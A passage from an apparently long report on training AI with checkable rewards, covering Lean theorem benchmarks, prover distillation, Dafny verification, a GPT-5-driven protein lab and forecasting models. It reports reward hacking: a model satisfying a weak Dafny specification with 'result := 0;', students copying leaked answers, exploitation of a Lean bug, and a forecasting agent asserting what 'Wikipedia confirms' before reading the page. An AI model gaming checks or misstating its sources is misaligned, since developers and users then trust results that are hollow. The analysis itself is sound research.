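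Neither figure is an error rate. Most of the findings are warnings about arithmetic. Lean gives every expression a value, so 2/0 is 0, the square root of −1 is 0, and 2 − 3 is 0 among the natural numbers. The checks flag any division, square root or subtraction that isn't guaranteed to avoid these cases, and many of the flagged statements are harmless. Half of the 398 proven faults are axioms in a single benchmark, ProverBench, and the totals count seven overlapping versions of miniF2F separately. But automatic checks can't detect most missing conditions. When Ammanamanchi and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to look for those in 92 problems, it caught 91% of the known mismatches, but about three-quarters of its alarms were false.

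One real fault is in a FormalMath problem about two sets of numbers. The first contains $a^2+1$ for every positive integer $a$, so it begins 2, 5, 10. The second contains $b^2-4b+5$, so it begins 1, 2, 5, 10, and the problem is to prove that the second set contains the first. The Lean version uses natural numbers, so $b^2-4b$ becomes 0 instead of −3 or −4 when $b$ is 1, 2 or 3. The second set then begins 5, 10, 17, and the theorem is false because 2 is missing.

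Faults like this lower scores by adding impossible problems. Ammanamanchi and colleagues gave two provers 20 problems with proven faults, and neither solved any. After the researchers corrected the statements, one prover solved three and the other solved two. Statements that are too weak raise scores instead, and the provers scored lower on a corrected version of ProofNet. A weak statement can also produce a false discovery. An AI system called Aristotle solved Erdős problem 124 because the formal version was easier than the question Erdős had meant, which nobody noticed until the system found a trivial proof.

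In training, an impossible statement wastes attempts, while a weak one, like a lax test, rewards a student for less than its developer intended.

### Translating statements into Lean

Training a prover takes more statements than experts can easily translate by hand, so developers have models translate them. In *Beyond Compilation*, Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026) measured how often such translations keep the original meaning. They had models translate 227 statements from university textbooks into Lean, without proofs. They accepted a translation if it compiled, meaning it was well-formed Lean, and two language models each gave it at least 9 out of 10 for matching the original. On a random sample of another system's translations, this rule agreed with the majority of three human reviewers 91.5% of the time.

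In a single try, GPT-5.2 wrote 54 translations that compiled, and 45 of them were acceptable. When it could revise using Lean's error messages, 203 compiled and 127 were acceptable. The feedback almost tripled the number of acceptable translations, but the number that compiled without being acceptable rose from 9 to 76. A model that revises until its translation compiles can end up with a valid statement of the wrong theorem.

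One of the textbook statements is that a non-empty set of square matrices must contain the identity matrix if it contains the product of any two members and the inverse of each. GPT-5.2's translation compiled, but Mathlib defines the inverse of a non-invertible matrix as the zero matrix. The set whose only member is the zero matrix therefore meets the translated conditions without containing the identity.

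Newer models make far fewer mistakes. In a single try, 94.3% of GPT-6 Astra's translations and 96.0% of Claude Opus 5.5's compiled. GPT-5.2, now the judge, accepted each model's translations of 83.3% of the statements. It rejected 54 translations that compiled, but reviewers who looked more closely classed only 4 of those as real errors and attributed most of the other rejections to mistakes by the judge. Opus 5.5 was one of the reviewers, nobody reviewed the accepted translations, and both models may have seen the textbooks in training. Still, in nine cases where GPT-5.2 had accepted one model's translation and rejected the other's, Lean proved the two equivalent.

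A judge's rejections become less informative as translations improve, even if the judge stays the same. Suppose it rejects 10% of good translations and accepts 10% of bad ones. If 30% of a model's translations are bad, 79% of the rejections are correct, but that falls to 8% if only 1% are bad. Research mathematics may remain harder to translate, because it often needs new definitions as well as statements. *MathAtlas* (2026) notes that earlier measurements of faithfulness covered easier mathematics and left out definitions.

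Translation errors also weaken Lean as a source of rewards. In *JURY-RL* (2026), a student answers each mathematics problem eight times, a model translates the student's most common answer into a Lean theorem, and a prover tries to prove it. If the proof succeeds, the attempts with that answer earn a reward. Of the answers this process accepted, 84.5% were right, compared with 75.9% for a language model acting as judge. But it accepted 88.0% of the right answers, fewer than the judge's 96.1%. The errors came from the steps before the proof, such as translation.

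A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on these imperfect rewards from Lean averaged 43.9% on nine benchmarks, the same as when it trained with the true answers. It averaged 41.8% when it trained with an answer key written by a teacher model. Two smaller students did about equally well with Lean and with the teacher's key.

### Provers that overtook their teacher

A clear case of overtaking dates from the summer of 2025. Lin, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Goedel-Prover-V2*, trained two students, with 8 and 32 billion parameters, from Alibaba's Qwen3 models. The main teacher was DeepSeek-Prover-V2, with 671 billion parameters, which held the record among open provers. Training had four main steps:

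1. The teacher and a smaller version of it wrote many Lean proofs, and the students imitated the correct ones.
2. The teacher and the students repaired failed proofs with the help of Lean's error messages, and the students learned from the repairs.
3. The students practised on new theorems of suitable difficulty. Some were unfinished parts of their own failed proofs, and others were easier or harder variants of existing problems. Where a theorem might be false, its negation became an exercise too.
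4. The students learned by a version of GRPO from Lean's verdicts on their own proofs, using theorems that they proved sometimes but no more than 75% of the time.

MiniF2F's test set has 244 problems from school competitions. PutnamBench, which had 644 problems at the time, covers the harder Putnam contest. A problem counts as solved if at least one attempt succeeds.

| Benchmark | Attempts per problem | Teacher | 8-billion student | 32-billion student |
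|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniF2F | 32 | 82.4% | 84.6% | 88.1% |
| MiniF2F | 8,192 | 88.9% | 90.2% | 92.2% |
| PutnamBench | 32 | 22 problems | – | 43 problems |

The small student's lead at 32 attempts is about five problems. The larger student's lead is more convincing, particularly on PutnamBench. When it could revise its proofs twice using Lean's error messages, it solved 86 problems with 184 attempts, while the teacher solved 47 with 1,024.

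This result comes closer to overtaking than any in software repair. Lean checked the proofs in both training and testing, but it makes almost no errors, so a better check isn't needed for testing, as with the household simulators. The result is open to some doubt because Lin and colleagues tested on Lean 4.9.0, which had the `apply?` bug, and the students had copied proofs from the family of models that triggered it. The bug accounts for three known proofs by that family, and the larger student led by 21 problems on PutnamBench, so the bug probably doesn't explain the result. Rechecking the proofs on a later version of Lean would settle the question.

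It is less clear why the students overtook their teacher. DeepSeek's prover wasn't the only source of help, because Qwen3 was already a capable model and Claude Sonnet 4 supplied 50,000 translated statements that helped train the translator. But the last step depends only on Lean's checks and, unlike the training in *SWE-growth*, has no rule that limits a student to the teacher's level.

Finding suitable theorems was a problem even with an exact checker. People inspected a sample of the unsolved problems in an older collection and found that over 80% were mistranslated. As in software repair, many of the tasks that a teacher fails may be impossible.

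Later gains by specialised open provers look smaller. *Pythagoras-Prover* (2026) reports 93.0% on MiniF2F with 2,048 attempts, about two problems more than Goedel-Prover-V2 solved with 8,192. On PutnamBench, it solved 93 problems without revising its proofs, compared with 86 for Goedel-Prover-V2, but it used 2,048 attempts to Goedel-Prover-V2's 184.

Agents that work on a proof over many steps have advanced much further. In January 2026 the leading one, Aleph Prover, had solved 668 of the 672 problems then in PutnamBench, according to *A Minimal Agent for Automated Theorem Proving* (2026). By September several systems had reported scores of 672 out of 672, according to *Numina Fuse* (2026). One of them runs on DeepSeek V4, a general model. *MerLean-Prover* also uses a general model, an unmodified Claude Opus 4.7, and solved all 12 problems of the 2025 Putnam contest. At this level it matters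 less which specialised prover taught which, because a general model can work directly with Lean's feedback. PutnamBench can also no longer separate the best systems. The perfect scores suggest that all its statements are provable, unless some of the proofs use a loophole.

### Fermat's Last Theorem and the finite simple groups

Contest problems have short proofs, but AI agents have also produced computer-checked proofs of much longer results. In September 2026 Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The company's *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (2026) reports that dozens of AI agents wrote it in 11 days under one researcher. In October Axiom Math announced a computer-checked version of the classification of finite simple groups, the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. The human proof runs to about 15,000 pages.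 According to Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026), dozens of agents directed by its staff completed the computer-checked version in 24 days, covering more than 600 pages of the human proof a day.

*Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (Tan, 2026) describes a project to formalise a recent result by the mathematician Peter Scholze, in which experts took a month just to translate the statement of one key theorem. The price of smaller proofs varies a good deal with their difficulty. With a limit of $100 per problem, Aleph Prover solved 500 PutnamBench problems at an average of $23. To reach 668, it needed a limit of $1,400, and the average rose to $68.

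The work on the classification also exposed errors, most of them minor, in published proofs that experts had relied on for years. This is good evidence that human readers miss errors, and an AI grader trained on human verdicts can learn to miss the same ones.

Cheap formalisation offers a way to check written proofs that doesn't depend on a reader's attention:

1. A model translates the theorem into Lean, and a person compares the translation with the original.
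2. Agents split the written proof into lemmas, or intermediate results, and translate those too.
3. The agents try to prove each lemma, following the written argument where they can.
4. If a lemma resists, they look for a gap in the argument, a bad translation or a missing piece of background theory.

The human reader then has to check only the theorem's statement and its definitions. Fermat's Last Theorem takes one line to state: no positive whole numbers satisfy $x^n + y^n = z^n$ when $n$ is a whole number greater than 2. The classification of finite simple groups takes much longer, because it lists 18 infinite families of groups and 26 exceptions, and each needs a formal definition. A mistake in one definition could mean that the proof is valid but proves a slightly different theorem.

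A successful formalisation proves the theorem but does not show that the written proof was sound. Agents that can fill gaps will also fill those the author left, as they presumably did wherever they found errors in the classification. If a student were rewarded whenever the agents succeeded, it could write sloppy proofs and leave the agents to repair them. A fairer reward would depend on how much the agents had to add. A failed formalisation also does not prove that the written argument is wrong.

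Formalisation that takes days is also too slow to check every training attempt. It is better suited to auditing a sample of the proofs that a faster grader has accepted, which could reveal kinds of error that several AI graders all miss.

### Programs proved against a specification

Developers can prove software correct in the same way. In the programming language Dafny, a programmer writes a specification for each piece of code, stating what the code may assume about its input and what must be true of its output. Dafny then tries to prove that the code meets the specification on every permitted input, whereas a test suite checks only the inputs it includes. As in mathematics, the proof doesn't show that the specification itself is right, so verified code can still fail to do what the programmer intended.

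Tan trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model by RLVR on Dafny versions of programming exercises. A program earned the full reward if Dafny proved it correct and a small one if it only compiled. On tasks outside the training set, the average reward rose from 0.022 to 0.581 out of 1.

In an exercise about packing cowbells into boxes, the specification required only that the result should not be negative:

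```
ensures result >= 0
```

The model's whole program was `result := 0;`. Dafny correctly proved that this meets the specification on every permitted input, though it doesn't solve the exercise. The program would have failed any test whose expected result is positive.

Another exercise was to find the area left on a farm after roads have crossed it. The specification included a helper function that calculates the answer, and the model's program just called that function. The program is correct, so the reward wasn't a false positive, but the student practised almost nothing. Tan examined only five tasks in this way, so it is unclear how much of the total reward came from such specifications.

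Tan next asked Claude Opus 4.5 to rate the specifications in a larger collection and kept 1,149 of 2,334 tasks. Training on the better tasks was much harder, and the average reward on held-out tasks peaked at 0.247 and fell to 0.097 by the end. A 30-billion-parameter model did better when it was allowed up to four attempts and could read Dafny's error messages. The share of tasks for which it produced a proved program rose from 5.4% to 31.1%.

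*Re:Form* (Yan, Che and colleagues, 2026) reports that students with as few as 0.5 billion parameters also outperformed much larger proprietary models at writing Dafny programs that verify, and that reinforcement learning improved the students further. The larger models, however, could hardly write such programs at all. The specifications in one of the benchmarks came from automatic translation, so their quality matters as much as the proofs.

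When a machine writes and checks the proof, nobody has checked the specification, so engineers test that too. Amazon has proved properties of Cedar, a language for deciding who may access what, and tests Cedar's Lean specification against the software Amazon runs. A student model's developer could similarly run ordinary tests on programs that Dafny has already proved correct, which can expose requirements that the specification leaves out. The proof still covers inputs that the tests miss.

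### Proof and understanding

Even a theorem with a faithful statement and a valid proof can disappoint mathematicians. In September 2026, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao and colleagues, 2026). They accept that AI can now solve major problems, but argue that solving them is only a proxy for the real goal of understanding, and that AI companies harm mathematics by treating famous problems as benchmarks.

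Their objection is that Lean doesn't check whether a proof helps people understand the result. A student that learns from Lean's verdicts earns the same reward for a proof that explains why a theorem is true as for thousands of lines that nobody can follow. Over time, it could get better at producing proofs that pass without getting better at producing proofs that explain, much as a model can learn to write code that passes tests but is hard to maintain. A checked proof can still help people understand a result, because they can look for a simpler argument without worrying that the theorem is false. But someone has to find that argument, and rewarding a model for solving the next problem doesn't train it to do so.

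The medallists question how much of mathematics consists of proving theorems. They don't deny that a student can overtake its teacher at that, but a proof checker can't measure a student's ability in the rest of mathematics.

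## Experiments in an automated laboratory

Lean can check most finished proofs in minutes, but Zitnik (2026) argues in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* that biomedicine has no equivalent. In mathematics and program search, a method can score huge numbers of candidates at negligible cost, whereas each biomedical test is slow, costly and only partly informative. Robots can take over much of the handling, but they can't shorten a reaction that needs 20 hours.

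### How GPT-5 designed protein mixtures

The main example comes from OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks, a company that builds robotic laboratories. They worked on cell-free protein synthesis, a way of making proteins without living cells. Breaking bacteria open releases a liquid, called lysate, that still contains the machinery for reading DNA and building proteins. Adding a DNA template, amino acids, salts and an energy source starts production. In *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, Smith, Wong and colleagues had GPT-5 design the mixtures, with the aim of making one protein at the lowest cost per gram.

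The team chose this protein because it glows green, which lets a machine read the yield from the brightness. Joy Jiao of OpenAI says in Scientific American's *AI-designed experiments run by robots hint at a new approach to biology* that designing the best experiment is usually hard to do and hard to verify.

The work ran in a loop:

1. GPT-5 designs a plate of 384 tiny wells. Each plate tests 78 mixtures, four times each, alongside samples of known concentration.
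2. A program rejects any design that the robots can't carry out.
3. The robots fill the wells, keep the plate at 30 °C, usually for 20 hours, and measure the glow.
4. GPT-5 reads the results, looks for patterns and designs the next plates, which takes it about an hour.

GPT-5 learned from the results by reading them, not by having its parameters retrained. The table lists the six rounds.

| Round | Plates | Mixtures | What was new |
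|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 146 | 7,502 | GPT-5 relied only on what it already knew |
| 1 | 32 | 1,656 | Results from round 0 |
| 2 | 64 | 3,586 | Some ingredients that GPT-5 had asked for |
| 3 | 48 | 3,211 | Internet access, a computer, fuller data, a rival laboratory's recipe, a new DNA template and better lysate |
| 4 | 62 | 4,244 | Results from round 3 |
| 5 | 128 | 7,809 | A marking scheme, written by experts, for choosing among GPT-5's designs |

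The rounds took six months. Smith and colleagues report a total of 29,527 different mixtures on 480 plates, although the figures for the separate rounds add up to only 28,008. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) attributes more than 36,000 mixtures on 580 plates to the six rounds, but in the full paper those are the totals for the whole campaign, which apparently included other tests.

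Besides loading the machines, people chose the scientific goal and the limits of the search, as Buntz (2026) reports in *A team of scientists and GPT-5 beat a protein cost benchmark*. Ginkgo's staff also wrote the robots' protocols and prepared the ingredients. In round 0, repeated samples of the same mixture often varied by more than 40%. The staff changed several stock solutions so that the robots could dispense them more accurately, and typical variation fell to 17%.

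### Where the saving came from

The best mixture made the protein for $422 per gram, 40% less than the previous record of $698, from Michael Jewett's laboratory at Stanford. The yield rose by 27%, from 2.39 to 3.04 grams per litre.

Part of the saving probably had little to do with GPT-5. Lysate and DNA make up more than 90% of the old recipe's cost. The new recipe contains 25% lysate instead of 30%, and a little over half as much DNA. The campaign used those amounts as its standard settings, so GPT-5 apparently didn't choose them. At the published costs, using less lysate and DNA saves about $330 per litre. If the old recipe had kept its yield with these smaller amounts, it would have cost about $560 per gram, halfway from its actual cost of $698 to the new recipe's $422.

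The other half came from cheaper ingredients and a higher yield, and Ginkgo's better lysate and new DNA template may have contributed to the yield. But a mixture with less lysate and DNA might well produce less protein, so GPT-5 may have helped keep the yield up. Running both recipes with the same lysate and DNA would help settle this. The published comparison instead sets the new measurements against figures Jewett's laboratory had reported.

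According to Buntz, GPT-5's six rounds also tested 24 times as many mixtures as the earlier work, which tested 1,231. The improvement in the recipe is real, but it doesn't establish that GPT-5 designs experiments better than Jewett's team does.

There is better evidence that GPT-5 contributed useful knowledge. Before seeing the rival recipe, it proposed replacing some expensive building blocks of RNA with cheaper precursors, a change central to Jewett's own saving. Costs also fell in rounds 1 and 2, before GPT-5 had internet access. Jewett calls the final recipe "broadly similar" to his own and says it is hard to know how much his laboratory's published work helped.

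### The arithmetic of delay

In the arithmetic experiment with a faulty checker, each training step used 256 scored attempts, four at each of 64 sums. If each mixture counts as one attempt, the whole laboratory campaign would have paid for

$$\frac{36{,}000}{256} \approx 141 \text{ steps},$$

or 115 steps if only the mixtures in the six rounds count. The arithmetic students trained for 500 steps, or 128,000 attempts. At Ginkgo's pace that would take 21 months.

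Smith and colleagues say that the laboratory produced enough data to support reinforcement learning. That is plausible for a narrow task, since 141 steps can change a model substantially. But the arithmetic students practised on 32,000 different sums, while the laboratory made mostly the same green protein. A student trained on these results might learn a lot about one recipe and little about designing experiments. Even the recipes don't fully carry over to other proteins. When the team tried one recipe on twelve others, a standard test detected six of them and a more sensitive test detected nine.

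Extra robots can't remove the wait between steps, because each step needs a model that has already learned from the previous one. If the laboratory takes $d$ hours per round and the model takes $h$, then $n$ rounds take at least

$$T = n(d+h).$$

With $d = 20$ and $h = 1$, 500 steps take 10,500 hours, or about 14 months, however many robots the laboratory has. Running more experiments per round reduces the number of waits. Six rounds need only five days of waiting by this formula, so most of the six months must have gone on work such as filling hundreds of plates, finding the cause of bad measurements, buying ingredients and preparing better lysate. Better organisation could therefore speed up such a campaign considerably before the reaction time became the limit.

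Larger rounds bring diminishing returns because GPT-5 has to design every plate in a round before it sees any of that round's results. If the quality of its designs follows a bell curve, the best of 100 would be about 2.5 standard deviations above the average, and the best of 10,000 only about 3.9. A new round lets the model use earlier results to improve the whole batch.

How much models gain from seeing results varies. In *Can AI Scientist Agents Learn from Lab-in-the-Loop Feedback?* (2026), an AI agent searched for treatments that change how cells look under a microscope. It made 53.4% more discoveries when it could learn from earlier results than when it relied only on prior knowledge. Zeng and Luo (2026), in *Does reflective LLM feedback survive a wet-lab-scale label budget?*, replayed recorded protein experiments in small rounds of 96 measurements. Over six rounds, a model that repeatedly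 revised its decisions did no detectably better than one that made a single recommendation at the start. The two results are compatible, because the first comparison tests whether any feedback helps and the second tests whether further rounds of reflection add to it. With so few measurements, though, a student may gain little from waiting for extra rounds.

The cost of ingredients was a smaller obstacle than time. At the final recipe's price, a 20-microlitre sample costs less than three cents, so a training step with 256 mixtures, each tested four times, would use about $26 of ingredients. Plates, machine time and staff would add to that.

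A grader model could save experiments by picking the most promising designs. In rounds 0 to 2, another language model, told to act as the head of a laboratory, criticised and scored GPT-5's designs. Some of the best mixtures came from designs with high scores and others from designs with low scores, and costs continued to fall in rounds 3 and 4, when the team stopped scoring. Smith and colleagues don't draw a firm conclusion from these results, but the results give no reason to trust the grader as a replacement for the laboratory.

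### Old models and tangled causes

The model that designed a slow experiment may be out of date by the time the experiment ends. GPT-5 came out in August 2025, and the laboratory results appeared on February 5, 2026. R&D World noted that OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex the same day. In November 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* reported laboratory evidence that proteins designed by the newer models bind to five targets. The GPT-5 campaign therefore gives only a lower limit on what current models can do.

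Old results are also less useful for training. Suppose the old model proposed a certain kind of mixture 1% of the time, and the current one proposes it 20% of the time. A hundred old results would contain only about one example of that kind. A developer can give that example extra weight, but then a single noisy measurement would strongly influence what the model learns.

Delay also makes it harder to tell which choice caused an improvement. The biggest jump came in round 3, when GPT-5 got its new tools, fuller data and the rival recipe, and the laboratory switched to better lysate and a different DNA template. Smith and colleagues attribute the jump to all these changes together. To separate their effects, the team would have had to make each change on only some plates. That takes extra plates and leaves some without improvements the team already has, which is hard to justify with only a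 few rounds left.

### When an experiment misleads

A physical measurement is a checker with random and systematic errors, like any other. Picking the best of many noisy measurements favours lucky ones. With 17% variation between repeats, the average of four repeats would typically be off by about 8.5%. Even if all 7,809 mixtures in round 5 were equally good, the luckiest would look about a third better than the average one. Retesting the winners, as the team did, removes most of this error.

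Retesting in the same plates wouldn't remove a systematic difference between the plates and the conditions in which people will use the recipe. The record of $422 comes from 2-millilitre tubes that people filled by hand. Mixtures in tubes generally make much more protein than those in small wells, probably because they get more oxygen. The table compares the old recipe with three of GPT-5's.

| Recipe | Cost in tubes ($ per gram) | Yield in tubes (grams per litre) | Yield in 384-well plates (grams per litre) |
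|---|---|---|---|
| Jewett's laboratory | 698 | 2.39 | About 0.25 |
| Cheapest in tubes | 422 | 3.04 | 0.29 |
| Good in both | 430 | 3.04 | 0.72 |
| Highest yield in plates | 466 | 2.77 | 0.78 |

The recipe that was cheapest in tubes was barely better than the old one in plates. Some of the plate figures are very noisy, and the team had already selected these recipes for doing well, so the table doesn't show that plate results are useless. But a student rewarded for yield in plates would learn to design mixtures for wells with little oxygen, which is ideal for someone who runs a robotic laboratory but partly wrong for someone who works with tubes.

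Patterns in the results can also mislead, because GPT-5 decided which mixtures got which ingredients. In round 5, mixtures containing spermidine, a cheap substance that GPT-5 thought would stabilise genetic material, had nearly twice the median yield of those without it. The same was true of adenosine, one of the cheaper substitutes for RNA building blocks. But GPT-5 may have added these ingredients to mixtures that were already good, and the two cheapest recipes in tubes contain neither. Smith and colleagues say that such explanations need further experiments, for example making the same mixtures with and without spermidine.

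In a newer project, Google connected AI agents to a robot that handles liquids. Google Research's *Grounding AI agents in biological reality*, from October 2026, reports that the agents eventually found proteins that bind tightly to cancer targets. According to the Chinese news report by 张 (2026), *AI智能体自主完成湿实验室闭环测试*, the system seemed to have found a better candidate in one search for molecules that recognise the muscle protein myoglobin. It then added control experiments, which showed that the molecule did not actually recognise myoglobin. The system changed its design rules and did better in the next round. Without the controls, it would have spent that round improving a molecule that didn't work.

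In 2023, researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory reported that their robotic laboratory, the A-Lab, had made 41 new compounds out of 58 targets in 17 days. The A-Lab heated powders and used software to identify the products from how they scattered X-rays. A group including the chemists Robert Palgrave and Leslie Schoop reanalysed the data and concluded in 2024 that the A-Lab had discovered no new materials. They argued that many of the products were probably known compounds in which different metal atoms are mixed at random, rather than the predicted compounds, in which each metal has its own place. The two kinds can produce very similar X-ray patterns. Gerbrand Ceder, who led the project, accepted that a person could analyse the samples more carefully, but said the aim had been to demonstrate what an autonomous laboratory could do.

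The robots may well have carried out the reactions correctly, so more of the same measurements wouldn't have resolved the dispute. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) argues more generally that the strength of a physical check is limited by the range of measurements it uses. A student rewarded by the A-Lab's software could have earned full credit for repeatedly making known compounds.

### More ideas than tests

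AI has made it easier to come up with hypotheses, but they still need to be tested. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) describes validation as the new bottleneck in science. It identifies how to validate AI-generated ideas as the biggest question that research agents raise for policymakers and funders.

Testing can become a bottleneck even as it speeds up. Suppose a laboratory used to generate 10 hypotheses a week and test them all. If AI helps it generate 15 and test 12, the backlog of untested hypotheses grows by three a week.

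When tests are scarce, choosing what to test becomes more valuable. If a laboratory can run 100 tests a month, a model whose proposals work 10% of the time produces ten discoveries, and one whose proposals work 5% of the time produces five. Even the best current models have trouble with this choice. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) gave AI agents the records of real laboratory projects up to a decision and asked for the next step. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 each met about 41% of the criteria. The agents interpreted earlier experiments well but rarely chose the right next one, although one-sentence hints showed that they had the necessary knowledge. The benchmark has only 20 tasks, and its criteria come from what the laboratory decided, so an agent with a better idea could lose marks for it.

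### What a student can copy

None of these projects trained a student on a teacher's experimental designs and then compared the two in a laboratory, but the way the work is done suggests that a student can copy its teacher's knowledge of chemistry and its habits of design, including a tendency to choose the wrong next experiment. It can also copy findings that took a long time to make. Jewett's laboratory tested more than a thousand mixtures to develop its recipe, and GPT-5 got the recipe from a preprint. But somebody has to make and test a new mixture to find out whether it is better than any already known to the teacher.

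The teacher also needs a laboratory and has to wait just as long for results as its student. If GPT-5 had needed no time to analyse the results, the shortest possible round would have fallen only from 21 hours to 20. A teacher with far more computing power can practise many more sums or proofs than its student, but it can't make a reaction finish sooner. Slow checks therefore slow both models, and may make it easier for a student to keep up in laboratory science than in mathematics.

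The teacher's developer can still gain a lead by running more experiments in parallel or choosing them better. The student's developer could narrow the gap in parallel experiments by renting a laboratory. In March 2026, Ginkgo opened its automated laboratory to outside researchers, with prices starting at $39 per run.

A specialised student might overcome the second obstacle. *Biology-in-the-loop* (2026) compares general language models with AssayFormer, a model built for experiments that alter genes to find out which ones affect a trait. AssayFormer did relatively poorly without results from earlier rounds, but it gained much more from those results than the language models did and consistently beat those models. Although the paper didn't compare a student with its own teacher, its findings suggest that a student could overtake a more knowledgeable teacher in a narrow field by making better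 use of the same experiments.

A student's developer would also be at a disadvantage if the teacher's developer kept its laboratory records private. The student might learn the $422 recipe by questioning the teacher, but it wouldn't get the measurements of the tens of thousands of other mixtures. Most of those mixtures were worse, and knowing which ones failed saves the teacher's developer from paying to test them again.

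## Recorded or predicted results in place of new experiments

Laboratory records are valuable partly because a developer can train on them without repeating the experiments. If nobody has recorded the result of what a student proposes, the developer can predict it with a chemical rule or a model fitted to earlier measurements. Either way, the student gets feedback in seconds. The table compares three such substitutes with waiting for a new result.

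| Substitute | Coverage | Error | Cost | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Settled questions, for learning to forecast | Unchanged | Worse if hindsight leaks in | Better | Better: seconds instead of weeks or months |
| Rules and predictors, for designing molecules | Worse: most rules ignore whether a molecule is stable, safe or useful | Worse where a predictor decides | Better | Better: seconds instead of days or weeks |
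| A simulated cell, for predicting the effects of genes | Unchanged | Worse: the simulator's mistakes enter the reward | Better, once somebody has paid for the data behind the simulator | Better: seconds instead of days or weeks |

### Forecasting events that have already happened

A language model's training data ends at some date, so a developer can ask it to predict later events whose outcomes are already recorded. The model gives a probability, and the developer can immediately compare it with the recorded outcome.

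In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) built such an archive from about 248,000 news articles. One model drafted questions from each article, and a second model checked and edited them, leaving about 52,000. One sample question is who will become Ukraine's prime minister by 17 July 2025. Chandak and colleagues then trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on the archive with GRPO and named it OpenForecaster.

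The archive removes the delay only temporarily. A newer model's training data may already contain the events, so its developer needs more recent questions, which become available only as new events happen.

Forecasters usually measure success by the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast $p$ and the outcome $y$, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If $q$ is the event's real probability given the evidence, the average penalty is

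$$\mathbb{E}\big[(p-y)^2\big] = (p-q)^2 + q(1-q).$$

The first term is zero only when the student reports $q$. The second is luck, which no forecast can change. A surprising outcome therefore acts like a random error that lowers the score of a good forecast on one question, but honest probabilities still score best over many questions.

Standard GRPO can spoil this property because it divides the scores in each group by their standard deviation. Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) prove in *AlphaBet* that this division can change which forecast training favours. Suppose an event has an 80% chance of happening and the student's forecasts cluster around 80%. Small differences between those forecasts change the penalty about four times as much when the event doesn't happen as when it does. Dividing by the standard deviation removes that difference, so the cases where the event doesn't happen count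 for too little, and training pulls the forecasts towards about 94%. In the experiments, models trained this way became overconfident, although they picked the most likely outcome about as well as before. Leaving out the division solved the problem.

### Small forecasters against larger models

Training on settled questions has let fairly small models match much larger ones. OpenForecaster had a better Brier score than GPT-OSS-120B on 302 new questions, although some other large models picked the right answer more often. Thinking Machines' *Training LLMs to Predict World Events (Guest Post with Mantic)* reports that Mantic, a forecasting company, trained GPT-OSS-120B on about 10,000 questions. Ye and colleagues trained GLM-4.5-Air to search the news before forecasting. Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026), in *Do Your Own Research*, did the same with a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model, using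 questions from Polymarket, a site where people bet on events.

| Student | Measure | Before | After | Larger model | Equal odds on every outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | Metaculus score (higher is better) | 38.6 | 45.8 | Gemini 3 Pro, slightly lower | 0 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | Brier score, several outcomes (lower is better) | 0.731 | 0.626 | Claude Sonnet 4.6, 0.624 | 0.771 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Brier score, yes or no (lower is better) | – | 0.254 | Claude Opus 4.5, 0.256 | 0.250 |

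In the last row, Afifi and colleagues' student finished just ahead of Opus 4.5, but answering 50% to all 265 questions would have beaten both. The questions were at least partly predictable, since the market's prices scored 0.189. An overconfident forecaster can score worse than a constant 50% even when its forecasts contain some information, and the student was still somewhat miscalibrated after training had reduced its miscalibration by about a third.

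The crowd's forecasts also beat GLM-4.5-Air. *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025) provides a small piece of evidence to the contrary, in which seven combined runs of a trained model made $52 in simulated bets on Polymarket, a 10% return.

Much of the improvement seems to come from stating probabilities better. Ye and colleagues gave several models the articles that GLM-4.5-Air had found before and after training. The articles found after training improved the Brier score by only 0.011 to 0.016. With the same articles, the trained version of GLM-4.5-Air scored about 0.06 better than the untrained one.

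Ye and colleagues also used each outcome more than once by having the student forecast the event from several earlier dates, using only the news available on each date. This turned 1,028 events into 3,965 exercises. The student scored 0.626 with this method and 0.668 with only one date per event.

These students had no teacher, so the results show only that recorded outcomes can make up for a difference in size. The comparisons also omit the strongest current models. This is partly unavoidable, because a model can't be tested fairly on events that are in its training data.

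### How hindsight leaks in

More than 40% of the draft questions that Chandak and colleagues selected contained the answer, for instance in the background note. A student can earn rewards on such questions by copying the answer, which does not help when the answer is unknown. Training on 30,000 questions with these leaks left in made the model worse at forecasting. Training improved its forecasting once the leaks were removed, and 10,000 fully filtered questions worked better than 30,000 with only the leaks removed.

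Hindsight can also come from the evidence. News sites update old pages, and a search engine may rank a page highly because of what happened later. Chandak and colleagues therefore used fixed monthly snapshots of the news, ending a month before each question's settlement date. Afifi and colleagues allowed live searches but filtered the results before the student saw them, using a list of banned sites, a program that removes later material by date, and a language model that looks for indirect hints.

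Memory is another possible source, because some of the answers may have been in Qwen3's training data. OpenForecaster's training questions go back to January 2024, and Alibaba hasn't published the data's cutoff date. Ye et al. and Afifi et al. avoided this problem by using only events from after the model's release.

A question written from a news report can reveal part of the outcome even if it doesn't include the answer. For example, "Who will become prime minister by 17 July?" implies that somebody will. This is less of a risk with Polymarket's questions, because people wrote them before anybody knew the outcome.

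Even without leaks, a forecast's outcome doesn't show whether the research behind it was sound. In one recorded test, Afifi and colleagues' student had to estimate on 11 June 2026 the probability that Donald Trump would have a diplomatic meeting with Iran by the end of the month. It wrote what "Wikipedia confirms" in the same step in which it requested the article, and the filter then rejected the page. Another search returned an article from August 2024. The student answered 20% and no meeting took place, so the penalty was 0.04. In training, that attempt would have earned 0.96 out of 1.

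### How ether0 earned its rewards

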